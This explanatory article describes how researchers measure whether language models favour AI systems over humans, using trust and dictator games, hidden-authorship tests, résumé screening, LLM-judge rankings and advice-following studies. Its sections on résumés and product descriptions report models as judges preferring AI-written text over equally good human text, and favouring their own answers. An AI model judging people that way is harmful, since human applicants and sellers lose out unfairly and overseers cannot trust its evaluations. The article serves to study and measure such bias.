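# Do AI systems favour other AI systems over humans? How to measure in-group bias in language models

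## What it would mean for an AI system to favour other AI systems

In-group bias means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders who differ in no other relevant way. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than half a century. In the past few years, researchers have begun to look for it in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to ask whether these models treat other AI systems better than they treat humans.

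The evidence conflicts. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that models often prefer a product or a scientific paper when another model, rather than a human, wrote its description. But *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that models follow advice from human experts much more readily than advice from other models.

### Models, agents and identity labels

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. It learns by predicting the next piece across an enormous body of writing, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people rate highly.

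An agent is a language model inside a larger program that lets it take actions such as sending messages, running code, buying things and assigning tasks. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of an agent. A profile sets the agent's role and identity, a memory carries information from one interaction to the next, and a reasoning and reflection step combines both with the current situation before the agent decides.

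A model's counterpart is the person or AI system that it deals with or believes it deals with. The model cannot see its counterpart, so it has to rely on text. That text may include an identity label, which tells the model whether the counterpart is a human, an AI or another copy of the same model. For instance, Bajaj and Tiganj gave models a yes-or-no question and added a sentence that began "I asked 9 domain experts the same question" and then reported the experts' answer. Other versions replaced the experts with friends or LLMs (large language models). No expert, friend or LLM had actually answered the question, so the counterpart existed only as a label in the prompt.

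A prompt can also assign the model a role, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 53 characters, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and then had models play money games in those roles. If a model playing a human analyst sends more to a human than to an AI, this could be an AI favouring outsiders or a human character favouring other humans. A model may also doubt a label in the prompt. Wang and colleagues emphasise what the agent believes about its counterpart, which may differ from what the prompt states.

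### Four meanings of "prefers AI"

A model may favour the way AI systems write. A judge that rewards fluent, orderly prose will pick such text without knowing who wrote it. Researchers look for this preference with a hidden-authorship test, which compares human-written and AI-written text without telling the model which is which. Laurito and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They measured how the stylistic traces of AI authorship affected the models' choices, and neither assumed nor checked that the models recognised an AI author. A human editor who likes tidy paragraphs might show the same preference without any loyalty to machines.

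A model may favour other AI systems because it reacts to the label "AI". To test this, researchers keep the content fixed and change only the identity label, so style cannot explain the result. Such tests are hard to build because a label often comes with a better argument or a longer prompt. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a study of when models drop an answer after a source disagrees with them, shows how much the measured effect can depend on these differences. In its cleanest comparison, an anonymous source and an "expert" gave the same two-sentence argument, and the prompts differed only in the sentence describing the source. The expert label raised the reversal rate in four newer models by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A variant with longer prompts compared the expert label with a neutral description of similar length.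 There, the label raised the reversal rate by 3.0 points in GPT-4o-mini and 3.6 points in GPT-5.6-terra.

Labels also carry associations. "Human expert" and "AI" differ in expertise as well as humanity, and expertise alone may explain why models defer to human experts. Bajaj and Tiganj found no comparable deference to humans whom the prompt described as friends.

**Favouring one's own model.** Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. A model with strong self-preference might not favour AI systems in general, and might even rank a rival company's model below a human. A test that compares only a human and the same model cannot distinguish self-preference from a general preference for AI, so it also needs to include a different AI system.

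**Relying on the better source.** Relying more on one source because the evidence shows it to be more accurate is warranted reliance, not bias. For example, if a program gets 99 in 100 sums of a certain kind right and a person gets 90, a model choosing between their answers to such a sum is warranted in picking the program's. It can be hard to establish what the evidence shows, because accuracy differs from task to task and AI systems' accuracy has changed fast. A model whose training text mostly describes older, weaker systems could rely on humans more than the current evidence supports, even without any dislike of AI.

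### In-group bias and the economics of discrimination

Psychologists use "in-group" for the people someone sees as belonging to the same group as themselves, and "out-group" for those outside it. In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel found that people favour their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups by something as arbitrary as a coin toss. He first attributed this to a general social norm of competition between groups. Critics objected that this explanation predicted little, and Tajfel and John Turner replaced it with social identity theory, which holds that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and want those groups to compare well with others. When they have no other way to achieve this, they can do so by giving their own group more.

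The definition of in-group bias applies readily to AI systems because it concerns only behaviour. The explanation that people favour their own group to protect their self-image is harder to apply, since a model could show the full pattern without having a self-image to protect. It might, for instance, have absorbed the pattern from human writing, as Wang and colleagues suppose. Finding in-group bias in a model therefore does not by itself show what its motives are, if it has any.

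Economists studied discrimination in hiring and wages, and focused more on its causes. Gary Becker (1957) described taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes dealing with a group and will give up some profit to avoid it. Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) described statistical discrimination, which requires no dislike. The employer cannot observe how productive an applicant is, so he or she relies on beliefs about the applicant's group. Phelps's version assumes the groups differ for reasons independent of employers' beliefs, while in Arrow's the beliefs can cause the difference. Later work added that an employer may still treat two groups with the same average productivity differently if he or she thinks one varies more or finds its members harder to judge.

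A model with a taste for AI systems would give up something of value to benefit one, with no prospect of a return. A model that discriminates statistically would favour AI counterparts only where it expects better results from them. Arrow's version of statistical discrimination also applies to AI. If models cooperate with AI systems because they expect cooperation, and those systems cooperate for the same reason, their expectations are accurate because they acted on them.

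Both accounts in their usual form leave out mistaken beliefs. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed the economics literature on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that 61.9% of the papers distinguished taste from statistical motives, while only 6.7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis. In their own experiment, "employers" saw profiles of 20 workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. They knew the workers' nationality, age and gender but not their scores on a question task. The employers offered Americans less than Indians. Because the two groups had done equally well, the standard reasoning would attribute the lower offers to taste, meaning dislike of Americans. But when asked what scores they expected, the employers wrongly predicted that the Americans had done much worse. After the researchers gave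 them the true group averages, the employers changed their offers in the direction that corrected the mistake.

Someone who treats a group worse because of a mistaken belief about it should change course when given credible figures, whereas someone who dislikes the group probably will not. This test is useful well beyond hiring. A researcher can run it on a model by adding the true records of human and AI counterparts to the prompt, provided the model believes them.

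Favouring AI counterparts because of an accurate belief that they perform better is warranted reliance. Economists would still call this discrimination, but it is not in-group bias, because the groups differ in a relevant way. Unequal treatment is in-group bias when it comes from a taste for AI or from a false belief about the groups. Unlike a taste, a false belief may be corrected by information alone.

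### The basic measurement

Nearly every test of the question comes down to one subtraction:

*AI-minus-human difference = average outcome with an AI counterpart − average outcome with a human counterpart, all else equal.*

The outcome may be dollars sent, points awarded, or the share of cases in which the model takes the advice. A positive number means that the AI counterpart does better. The most important condition is "all else equal", which means that the task, wording and stakes stay the same and only the counterpart's identity changes. Researchers have long used this design to study people. Bohren and colleagues point to the best-known case, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers identical résumés under names that suggested different groups and counted the callbacks for each group.

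Researchers need the average because one answer from a model proves little. Many models choose among likely continuations partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bajaj and Tiganj set it to zero, for the most predictable output, and averaged over 300 questions from each of three datasets. Xie and colleagues set it to one and averaged over their 53 characters. Both averages depend on the questions or characters the researchers picked as well as on the model.

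It helps to add a third condition in which the prompt doesn't identify the other player. Vicuna-33b, one of the older models that Xie and colleagues tested, sent $0.40 more than in this unlabelled condition when the prompt called the other player a human, and $0.84 less when it called the player an AI agent. The AI-minus-human difference is −$1.24, and about two thirds of it comes from sending less to the AI. Without the unlabelled condition, the same difference could have come entirely from sending more to humans.

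A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because a model might expect better repayment from AI counterparts but prefer to give to humans, and the two could cancel out. More generally, Bohren and colleagues prove that many combinations of taste and belief produce exactly the same gap in treatment. More trials of the same test will measure that gap more precisely but won't identify its source. Identifying it requires a second test that removes one of the possible sources.

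### Five games

Economic games suit this because their rules are short and a researcher can change one at a time. They also measure revealed preference (what a model's choices show) rather than stated preference (what it says when asked whom it trusts). Researchers who study humans have good reason to want both. Falk and Zehnder (2012) note in *A City-Wide Experiment on Trust Discrimination* that the usual survey question, whether "most people can be trusted", doesn't specify who "most people" are, and that people lose nothing by answering it untruthfully.

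**The trust game**, or investment game, comes from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995). *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) uses a version in which two players start with $10 each. The first sends any part of the $10 to the second, and the experimenter triples it. The second player then chooses how much to return. If the first sends *N* and the second returns *R*, they finish with 10 − *N* + *R* and 10 + 3*N* − *R*. A second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing, so they end with $20 between them when they could have had $40 if the first had sent everything. But people do send and return money. In the 1995 experiment, first players sent $5.16 on average and got $4.66 back.

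In **the dictator game**, the only decision is how much of a sum the first player gives to the second. The gift is not usually multiplied, but Cox used a version that matches the trust game, including the tripling, except that the second player cannot send anything back, so the first player cannot be giving as an investment.

In **the ultimatum game**, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. Because the responder can refuse, a generous offer may come from kindness or from fear of refusal. A model that offers less to an AI may do so only because it expects an AI to accept less.

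In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With typical stakes, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. A player may cooperate out of goodwill or in the hope that the other will cooperate too, and we can't tell which from a single round.

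**The public goods game** extends the same problem to a group. Say four players have $10 each and may put any amount into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Players get back only 50 cents for each dollar they contribute. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with $20. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, that player finishes with $25 and the others with $15. A researcher can change the mix of AI and human players in the group and see whether the model's contribution changes.

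### Trust or liking: a worked example

Suppose a model plays Cox's two games, the trust game and the matching dictator game, with partners that the prompt labels as AI or human. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Average amount sent | To an AI | To a human | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | $7 | $5 | +$2 |
| Dictator game | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| Trust game minus dictator game | $4 | $2 | +$2 |

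The $2 gap in the top row comes from what the model expects in return. In the dictator game, where no repayment is possible, the model gives $3 to both the AI and the human, so it shows no greater wish to benefit the AI. It gives the additional $4 to the AI and $2 to the human only when they can send money back. The top row alone therefore doesn't show that the model likes AI systems better.

Whether this gap is bias depends on how much counterparts actually return. Because the money triples, the first player breaks even when the second returns a third of what arrives. Suppose human counterparts return a third. The model sends $5, the human receives $15 and returns $5, and the model finishes with the $10 it started with. If AI counterparts return half, the model sends $7, the AI receives $21 and returns $10.50, and the model finishes with $13.50. The AI is then the better investment, and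 the extra $2 is warranted. But if AI counterparts also return only a third, the gap rests on a false belief about AI systems. This is in-group bias caused by error, the kind of mistake Bohren's employers made about Americans.

Research on people has found both outcomes. *Discrimination in a Segmented Society* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) had Israeli Jewish students play games against partners of different ethnic origin. In the trust game, men sent less money to men of Eastern origin. This pattern did not hold in the dictator game, so Fershtman and Gneezy attributed the mistrust to a mistaken ethnic stereotype rather than a taste for discrimination. In the ultimatum game, the discrimination reversed direction because a different stereotype came into play. If they had run only one game, they would have reached a simpler but wrong conclusion.

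Falk and Zehnder ran a trust experiment with about 1,000 residents of Zurich. Each first player decided how much money to send to a stranger from each of the city's 12 districts and estimated how much would come back. Players trusted some districts more than others, and people from the more trusted districts were generally more willing to repay. Players also sent more to strangers from their own district. Falk and Zehnder attributed this apparent in-group bias at least partly to better information, because players' beliefs about their own district were more accurate than outsiders' beliefs about it. A model might likewise predict other models better than it predicts people. Some of its apparent favouritism would then come from better information, and researchers could find this out only by checking its predictions against what real counterparts do.

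The subtraction has limits even with human players. As *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) notes, it assumes that players send more than the dictator amount only because they expect repayment. But a player might expect the same repayment from two counterparts and still send them different amounts, because the player is surer of one or minds betrayal more when a person commits it. Asking players how much they expect back, as Falk and Zehnder did, is a partial check.

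The results are harder to interpret when the player is a model. It is not obvious what an AI would do with the $3 that the model gives it in the dictator game. A model could therefore favour AI systems in other ways without giving them more money, and the row of equal gifts would hide this. The model also may not respond to the difference between the games. Cox's human players sent $6.0 on average in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. Xie and colleagues found a much smaller drop for GPT-4, from $6.9 to $6.3, and no such drop for smaller models such as Llama2-13b. If a model sends as much when repayment is impossible as when it is likely, its trust-game transfers are very weak evidence of trust, however the counterpart is labelled.

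## Testing whether models prefer AI-written text when authorship is hidden

In a trust game, researchers can tell the model whether its counterpart is a human or an AI. In a hidden-authorship test, they don't tell the model who wrote the description of each option, and they count how often it chooses the option that an AI described.

The design comes from hiring studies like Bertrand and Mullainathan's. Laurito and colleagues modelled their experiments on one by Magnus Carlsson and Dan-Olof Rooth (2007), who sent Swedish employers applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. The AI version varies writing style instead of the name. A researcher can change the name on an application without changing anything else, but changing a text's style changes the text itself, so one version may be better than the other. Most of the argument over these tests is about this possible difference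 in quality.

### How the test works

Laurito and colleagues used human-written descriptions of 109 products on a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had a model write a second description of each. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human text to a list of features without any sales language, and the model wrote from that list, so the person and the model worked from roughly the same facts. For papers, the model read everything except the abstract and wrote a new one. These abstracts were two or three times as long as the human ones until the researchers limited the length in the prompt. For films, the model got only the title and year and had to supply the plot, so the two summaries could differ in content as well as style.

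Next, a model read both descriptions and recommended a product or film to buy, or a paper for a literature review. The prompt did not ask which text was better written. Both advertisements were for the same product, so the buyer would get the same thing either way, whereas a model asked to grade writing could fairly reward the better text. The researchers showed every pair in both orders to offset position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt.

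Finally, people made the same choices, also without knowing who had written what. This human baseline is there to separate bias from quality. If AI descriptions really are better, people should choose them more often too, so Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the difference:

*AI–AI bias = share of choices in which models pick the AI-described item − share in which people pick it.*

### Products, papers and films

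Five models served as both authors and choosers: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. All date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind the models in use at the end of 2026. People judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The figures below come from the final version, which *PNAS* published in July 2025.

| Items | Author of the AI text | Models choosing the AI-described item | People choosing it | Difference (points) |
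|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | +53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | +37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | +17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | +11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | +12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The evidence for bias is strongest for products. People mostly preferred the human-written advertisements, while the models strongly preferred GPT-4's, so better writing can explain the models' choices only if people failed to notice it or held it against the product. The evidence from paper abstracts is much less clear. People also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, which suggests that these had real merits, and those merits may account for much of the models' 78% preference for them. For films with summaries by GPT-3.5, bias isn't needed to explain the results.

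The human baseline is also based on little data. It came from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. As a rough calculation, if the assistants' individual rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of six people would be uncertain by about 16 points in either direction at the 95% level. The product differences of 53 and 37 points are much larger than that, but those for papers and films are about as large as the uncertainty or smaller.

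Even with a precise baseline, the gap between models and people in the product result would combine the preferences of both. A chooser with no preference would pick the AI-described product half the time. Models picked the products GPT-4 described 39 percentage points more often than that, and people picked them 14 points less often. About a quarter of the 53-point gap therefore comes from people's dislike of GPT-4's advertising copy.

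The models' choices are also noisy. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the 21,828 valid choices in the public data. In one unstable case, GPT-3.5 chose the AI-written film summary 54%, 66% and 70% of the time across three runs of the same prompts. Position bias was also large. In the runs with enough detail to check, the order of the options rather than their content decided a median of 40% of the items. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this bias mostly pulls the rates towards 50%, which would hide a preference rather than create one.

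Żatuchin also tested whether the models preferred AI text in general or only their own. The same five models wrote the text and made the choices, giving 25 combinations for each kind of item, five of which had a model judging its own writing. For products, the models chose the AI text 78.8% of the time on average when it was their own and 77.5% when another model had written it. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of five points, so any self-preference was small compared with the general preference for AI text. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time.

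A general preference for AI text is relevant to in-group bias because it also favours text from competitors' models. But the same preference would appear if all five models had simply learned similar ideas about what a good product description sounds like.

### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, applied the test to the job market, where it originated. They used 2,245 résumés that real job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. In each one they replaced only the short summary at the top, using a model to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. They then showed the same model the human summary and its own, in random order, and asked it which candidate was stronger, although both summaries described the same person.

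Xu and colleagues report bias as the rate at which a model chooses its own summary minus the rate at which it chooses the human one. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9% if the two were alike on every measured feature of quality. In the latest version of the study, revised in February 2026, six of the nine models had a bias between 67% and 82% after adjusting for these features. The smaller Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B had biases of 28% and 12%, and the smallest model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, showed none.

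The adjustments cover length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. They are needed because the AI summaries often contained more information. In one example, the applicant's own summary mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and skill with network problems, while GPT-4o's summary adds a university degree, a second language and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. The choosing model saw only the summaries, so it had good reason to think GPT-4o's described a stronger candidate. Xu and colleagues therefore ran another version of the experiment in which the models only polished the human summary and had to preserve its content. The preference shrank, but most models still had it.

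The researchers also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who wrote them. The three models in this check, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, kept choosing their own summaries even where people judged the human one better. This is more direct evidence than the statistical adjustment because it doesn't depend on the researchers having measured the right features. However, the sample was small, with three people judging each comparison and each person judging 30 pairs.

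Much of this bias may be a preference for AI text in general, which would make *self-preferencing* the wrong word for it. The bias was far weaker when the rival summary came from another AI system. After the adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5% over LLaMA-3.3-70B's and by 12% over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When human judgments were used to measure quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model. This fits Żatuchin's finding that models have a common preference for AI text. Settling the question would require having GPT-4o choose between a human's summary and DeepSeek-V3's, but the study contains no such pairs.

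To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each run entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with the evaluating model's own. The model then picked four of the ten résumés for interview. Averaged over three evaluating models, résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. If 60% is a relative increase, résumés with the model's summary took about 2.5 of the four places. They took 3.5 if it is a gap of 60 percentage points between selection rates, which is how the study uses "more likely" elsewhere.

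The effect would probably be smaller in real shortlists, where applicants differ in their qualifications. Here each candidate competed mainly against another version of their own résumé, so the models had little except style to choose on. The bias also shrank when the researchers told the models not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumés. LLaMA-3.3-70B's bias fell from 79% to 30%, though GPT-4o's fell only from 82% to 61%.

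### How much models prefer their own text

Newer studies leave out human writing and compare AI systems with one another. They show how large self-preference is in current models and how much the measured size depends on the method.

The obvious measure is how often a model ranks its own answer above the others, but a model that writes the best answers should do so often. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. The bias for one answer is

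*average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.*

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's bias is +2. This controls for the answer's quality, because every judge ranks the same answer.

All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. If all the judges were equally biased, each would be lifting its own answer by about 1.07 places. Bias varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers between first and second place on average, while the others put them between fourth and fifth, a bias of 2.94. The smaller Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 19% of the competition, but still put them 0.32 places higher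 than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of the competition, but its bias was only 0.97 because the others already placed them about second, which left little room for a higher figure.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found a more mixed result when they tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point as equally good. They counted how often a model chose its own answer over an equal one whichever answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it settled on a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, against 43% for the comparison, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored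 −23 points, meaning that it tended to choose other models' answers over its own. Eight models favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text and three showed no clear lean.

Across all 20 models, Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, although they say that more capable models are often more biased. Thirteen of the 20 could usually tell a clearly good answer from a clearly worse one. Of these, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were close to neutral. Self-preference also differed between two versions of the same model, at 2 points for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 23 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

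Every model favoured itself in one study and fewer than half did in the other, perhaps because the studies used different models, tasks and comparisons. Ansari and colleagues compare different judges of one answer. Yang and colleagues compare one judge's choices among different answers, so they rely on the scores to make those answers equal. A model will seem to favour itself if all judges like its writing slightly more than its scores suggest, and to favour others if they all like it less. The subtraction doesn't remove this effect, because the comparison pairs contain none of the model's own text. The rankings are therefore better evidence on whether a model gives its own work special treatment, at least for medical answers.

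*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's text than people do, then subtracts the same measure for six unrelated AI judges. The remainder was positive for most pairs of judge and author. In some of those pairs, the judge and author were different models from the same family, so the result mixes preference for a model's own text with preference for text from related models.

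### Whether AI text is simply better

The main objection to all the tests that compare AI text with human writing is that models may choose the AI text because it is better, as it sometimes is. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to questions about diabetes without knowing who had written them. They gave the AI's answers an average of 4.37 and other clinicians' answers 3.58, so a model that preferred the AI's answers would have agreed with the experts.

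The two sets of answers also differed markedly in length, which complicates the comparison because AI judges tend to reward length for its own sake. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after allowing for which model wrote it. They also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long medical answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

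Several of the controls above answer part of the objection. Asking the model to choose a product rather than a text removes the most innocent explanation, that it simply picks the better-written text, since a well-written advertisement doesn't make the product better. Length limits and statistical adjustments account for the differences researchers thought to measure. The human baseline, the most important control, is meant to account for the rest.

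But the baseline assumes that people notice everything that matters in a text, and they may not, because people skim. A model that reads every line might prefer AI descriptions because they state the relevant features more completely, or in a form it is less likely to misread. That preference could still harm human sellers, but it would not be in-group bias. Researchers could test for this by making the human-described product better, for example by giving it a longer warranty at the same price, and counting how often the model chooses the worse product. A model that was only looking for clear information should usually choose the better one.

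The baseline also depends on who the human judges are. Research assistants disliked AI-written advertisements, while clinicians liked AI-written medical answers, and neither group's preferences are a neutral standard for the other's task. Having AI systems score the quality, as Yang and colleagues do, would be cheaper, but it can't settle whether the human or AI text is better. If AI systems generally favour AI writing, their scores will contain the bias that the researcher wants to remove.

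Models evidently do not prefer AI text in every choice. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in different styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. The researchers randomly divided 556 people into three groups. One of these groups and 13 models then chose which passage fitted the style better, without knowing who had written either. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time, and the people chose it 55.3% of the time. On the measure that Laurito and colleagues use, that is a bias of about six points against AI text. However, the human author was a celebrated novelist rather than someone selling goods online, the models may have seen his book in training, and they were judging the writing itself.

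### Hidden authors and known ones

Hiding the author keeps labels from influencing the choice, but it also prevents the test from measuring how a model treats a counterpart it knows to be an AI. Haverals and Martin also ran their comparison with labels, using the models and the other two groups of people, and got very different results. When the labels were correct, the 13 models chose the AI passage only 29.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under the human author's name, the models chose it 64.1% of the time. This 34-point swing in favour of work labelled as human was two and a half times the size of the swing among people.

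Labels had much less effect on the medical rankings. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. However, every answer came from an AI, so revealing the names could not test whether models favour AI authors over human ones.

Choosing an AI-written text may also benefit a person rather than an AI, such as a job seeker who gets an interview thanks to an AI-written summary or a seller who uses a chatbot to write an advertisement. Laurito and colleagues expect that, while AI systems act mainly as assistants, the losers will be people who cannot or will not pay for AI help with their writing. A model could prefer a human seller's AI-written advertisement and still rate a seller lower when that seller is identified as an AI.

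## Testing whose advice models follow: humans, algorithms or other models

When a model is given advice, the prompt often includes the source. For example, an agent reviewing a medical scan might be given conflicting assessments from a radiologist and a computer program. To study such cases, researchers tell the model the source of each piece of advice and record which advice it follows.

Most of the methods come from research on people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion, which means trusting an algorithm less, relative to a human, than its record warrants. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite error, trusting the algorithm too much.

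The simplest test is to ask a model how much it trusts each adviser, which gives a stated preference. A researcher can also show the model both advisers' past predictions with the true outcomes and make it bet on one of them. The researcher knows from the record which adviser is better, so can easily count bets on the worse one. A third test is to attach an adviser's answer to a question and see whether the model gives up the answer it would have reached alone. This is closest to agent work, where a model often receives another system's conclusion without a record of that system's reliability.

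### Ratings and bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked the same eight models for ratings and for bets. They ran the main tests in mid-2024 on a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: GPT, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.

The ratings covered 27 tasks, ranging from piloting a plane to recommending music. Of these, 26 came from a survey of people by Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019), and one, on estimating air traffic, was new. For each task, a model rated its trust in "an algorithm" and in a suitable human expert, such as a pilot or a radio DJ, from 1 to 100. The prompt did not mention how well either had performed.

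All eight models trusted the human experts more. The average gap ran from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B, and five models favoured the human in every task. People in the original survey did so in 77% of tasks. The models' gaps tended to be larger on tasks where people's were larger, as we would expect if the models had learned the attitude from human writing. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language model outputs exhibit algorithm aversion?*, likewise found that GPT-3.5 trusted algorithmic tools less when a decision centred on people and more when it centred on machines.

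When Bo and colleagues replaced "algorithm" with "LLM agent", the models' stated trust in the machine fell and their preference for humans grew. This is evidence against in-group bias in stated trust, because the models gave lower ratings to the kind of system most like themselves.

The bets covered six of the tasks, including predicting heart disease, students' grades and reoffending. In the heart disease task, the researchers showed a model what a cardiologist and an algorithm had predicted for ten patients, and which patients had the disease. The model then had to bet $100 on which of the two would get another case right. In half of the trials the algorithm was 90% accurate and the cardiologist 50%, and in the other half these figures were swapped. An unbiased model that always spotted the better predictor would bet on the algorithm half the time.

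The models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time for student performance and reoffending. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. Of the 48 combinations of model and task, 35 showed a statistically significant preference for the algorithm and three for the human.

The size of the error depended heavily on the model. The table gives each model's chance of betting on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the study's regression coefficients. It includes results from a January 2026 rerun on newer models.

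| Models | When the human is better | When the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

In 2024, the smaller models usually bet on the algorithm even when the human was far more accurate. The larger models usually bet on the human when the human was more accurate, but they made the wrong choice much more often in those cases than when the algorithm was more accurate. The study's main conclusion, that models choose the algorithm even when it performs worse, therefore fits the smaller models much better than the larger ones.

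Ten predictions are a short record, but a gap this large is still fairly strong evidence. For someone who starts with no opinion about either predictor, nine correct predictions against five make it about 97% likely that the first is more accurate. Only a firm prior belief in algorithms would justify betting on the predictor with the worse record, and the same models had just given algorithms the lower ratings.

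A quirk of the prompt is also unlikely to explain the result. Bo and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with two algorithms instead of a human and an algorithm, and the models as a whole did not consistently prefer either one.

### The rerun on newer models

The rerun used GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4, again with a larger and a smaller model from each family. The ratings no longer favoured humans. Five of the six models showed no significant difference between their average scores for the human and the algorithm, and GPT-5 slightly favoured the algorithm. All six gave the algorithm the higher score more often than chance would predict. Both results are possible if the algorithm usually scored slightly higher and the human sometimes scored much higher. The models still tended to prefer human experts for subjective tasks.

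The betting bias also shrank and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Bo and colleagues suggest that the newer models were better at working out who had the stronger record. Bias is hard to detect in such models when one predictor is right 90% of the time and the other is no better than a coin toss, because they almost always identify the better one. Predictors with accuracies of, say, 70% and 60% would be harder to tell apart from ten examples, which would make the test more sensitive.

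The study can't show why the ratings changed. Bo and colleagues mention two possible causes, changes in the models' reasoning and more favourable views of AI in recent training text. If the training text is the cause, the ratings may partly reflect public opinion about AI and could change again with it.

### What the gap between ratings and bets means

In 2024, all eight models favoured the human more often in their ratings than in their bets, by a ratio of 2.6 to 1 for the median model. By 2026 this had reversed, and models favoured the algorithm more in their ratings than in their bets.

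The economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues (2000) found that what people say about trust in questionnaires doesn't predict how they behave. The same may be true of the models, but their two tests differed in more than whether they asked for a rating or a bet. The ratings came with no evidence about either adviser, while the bets came with ten outcomes. A model could trust cardiologists more in general and still misread a table of their predictions. The comparison also counted any higher rating for the human as a choice of the human, so a score of 71 against 70 carried the same weight as 90 against 10.

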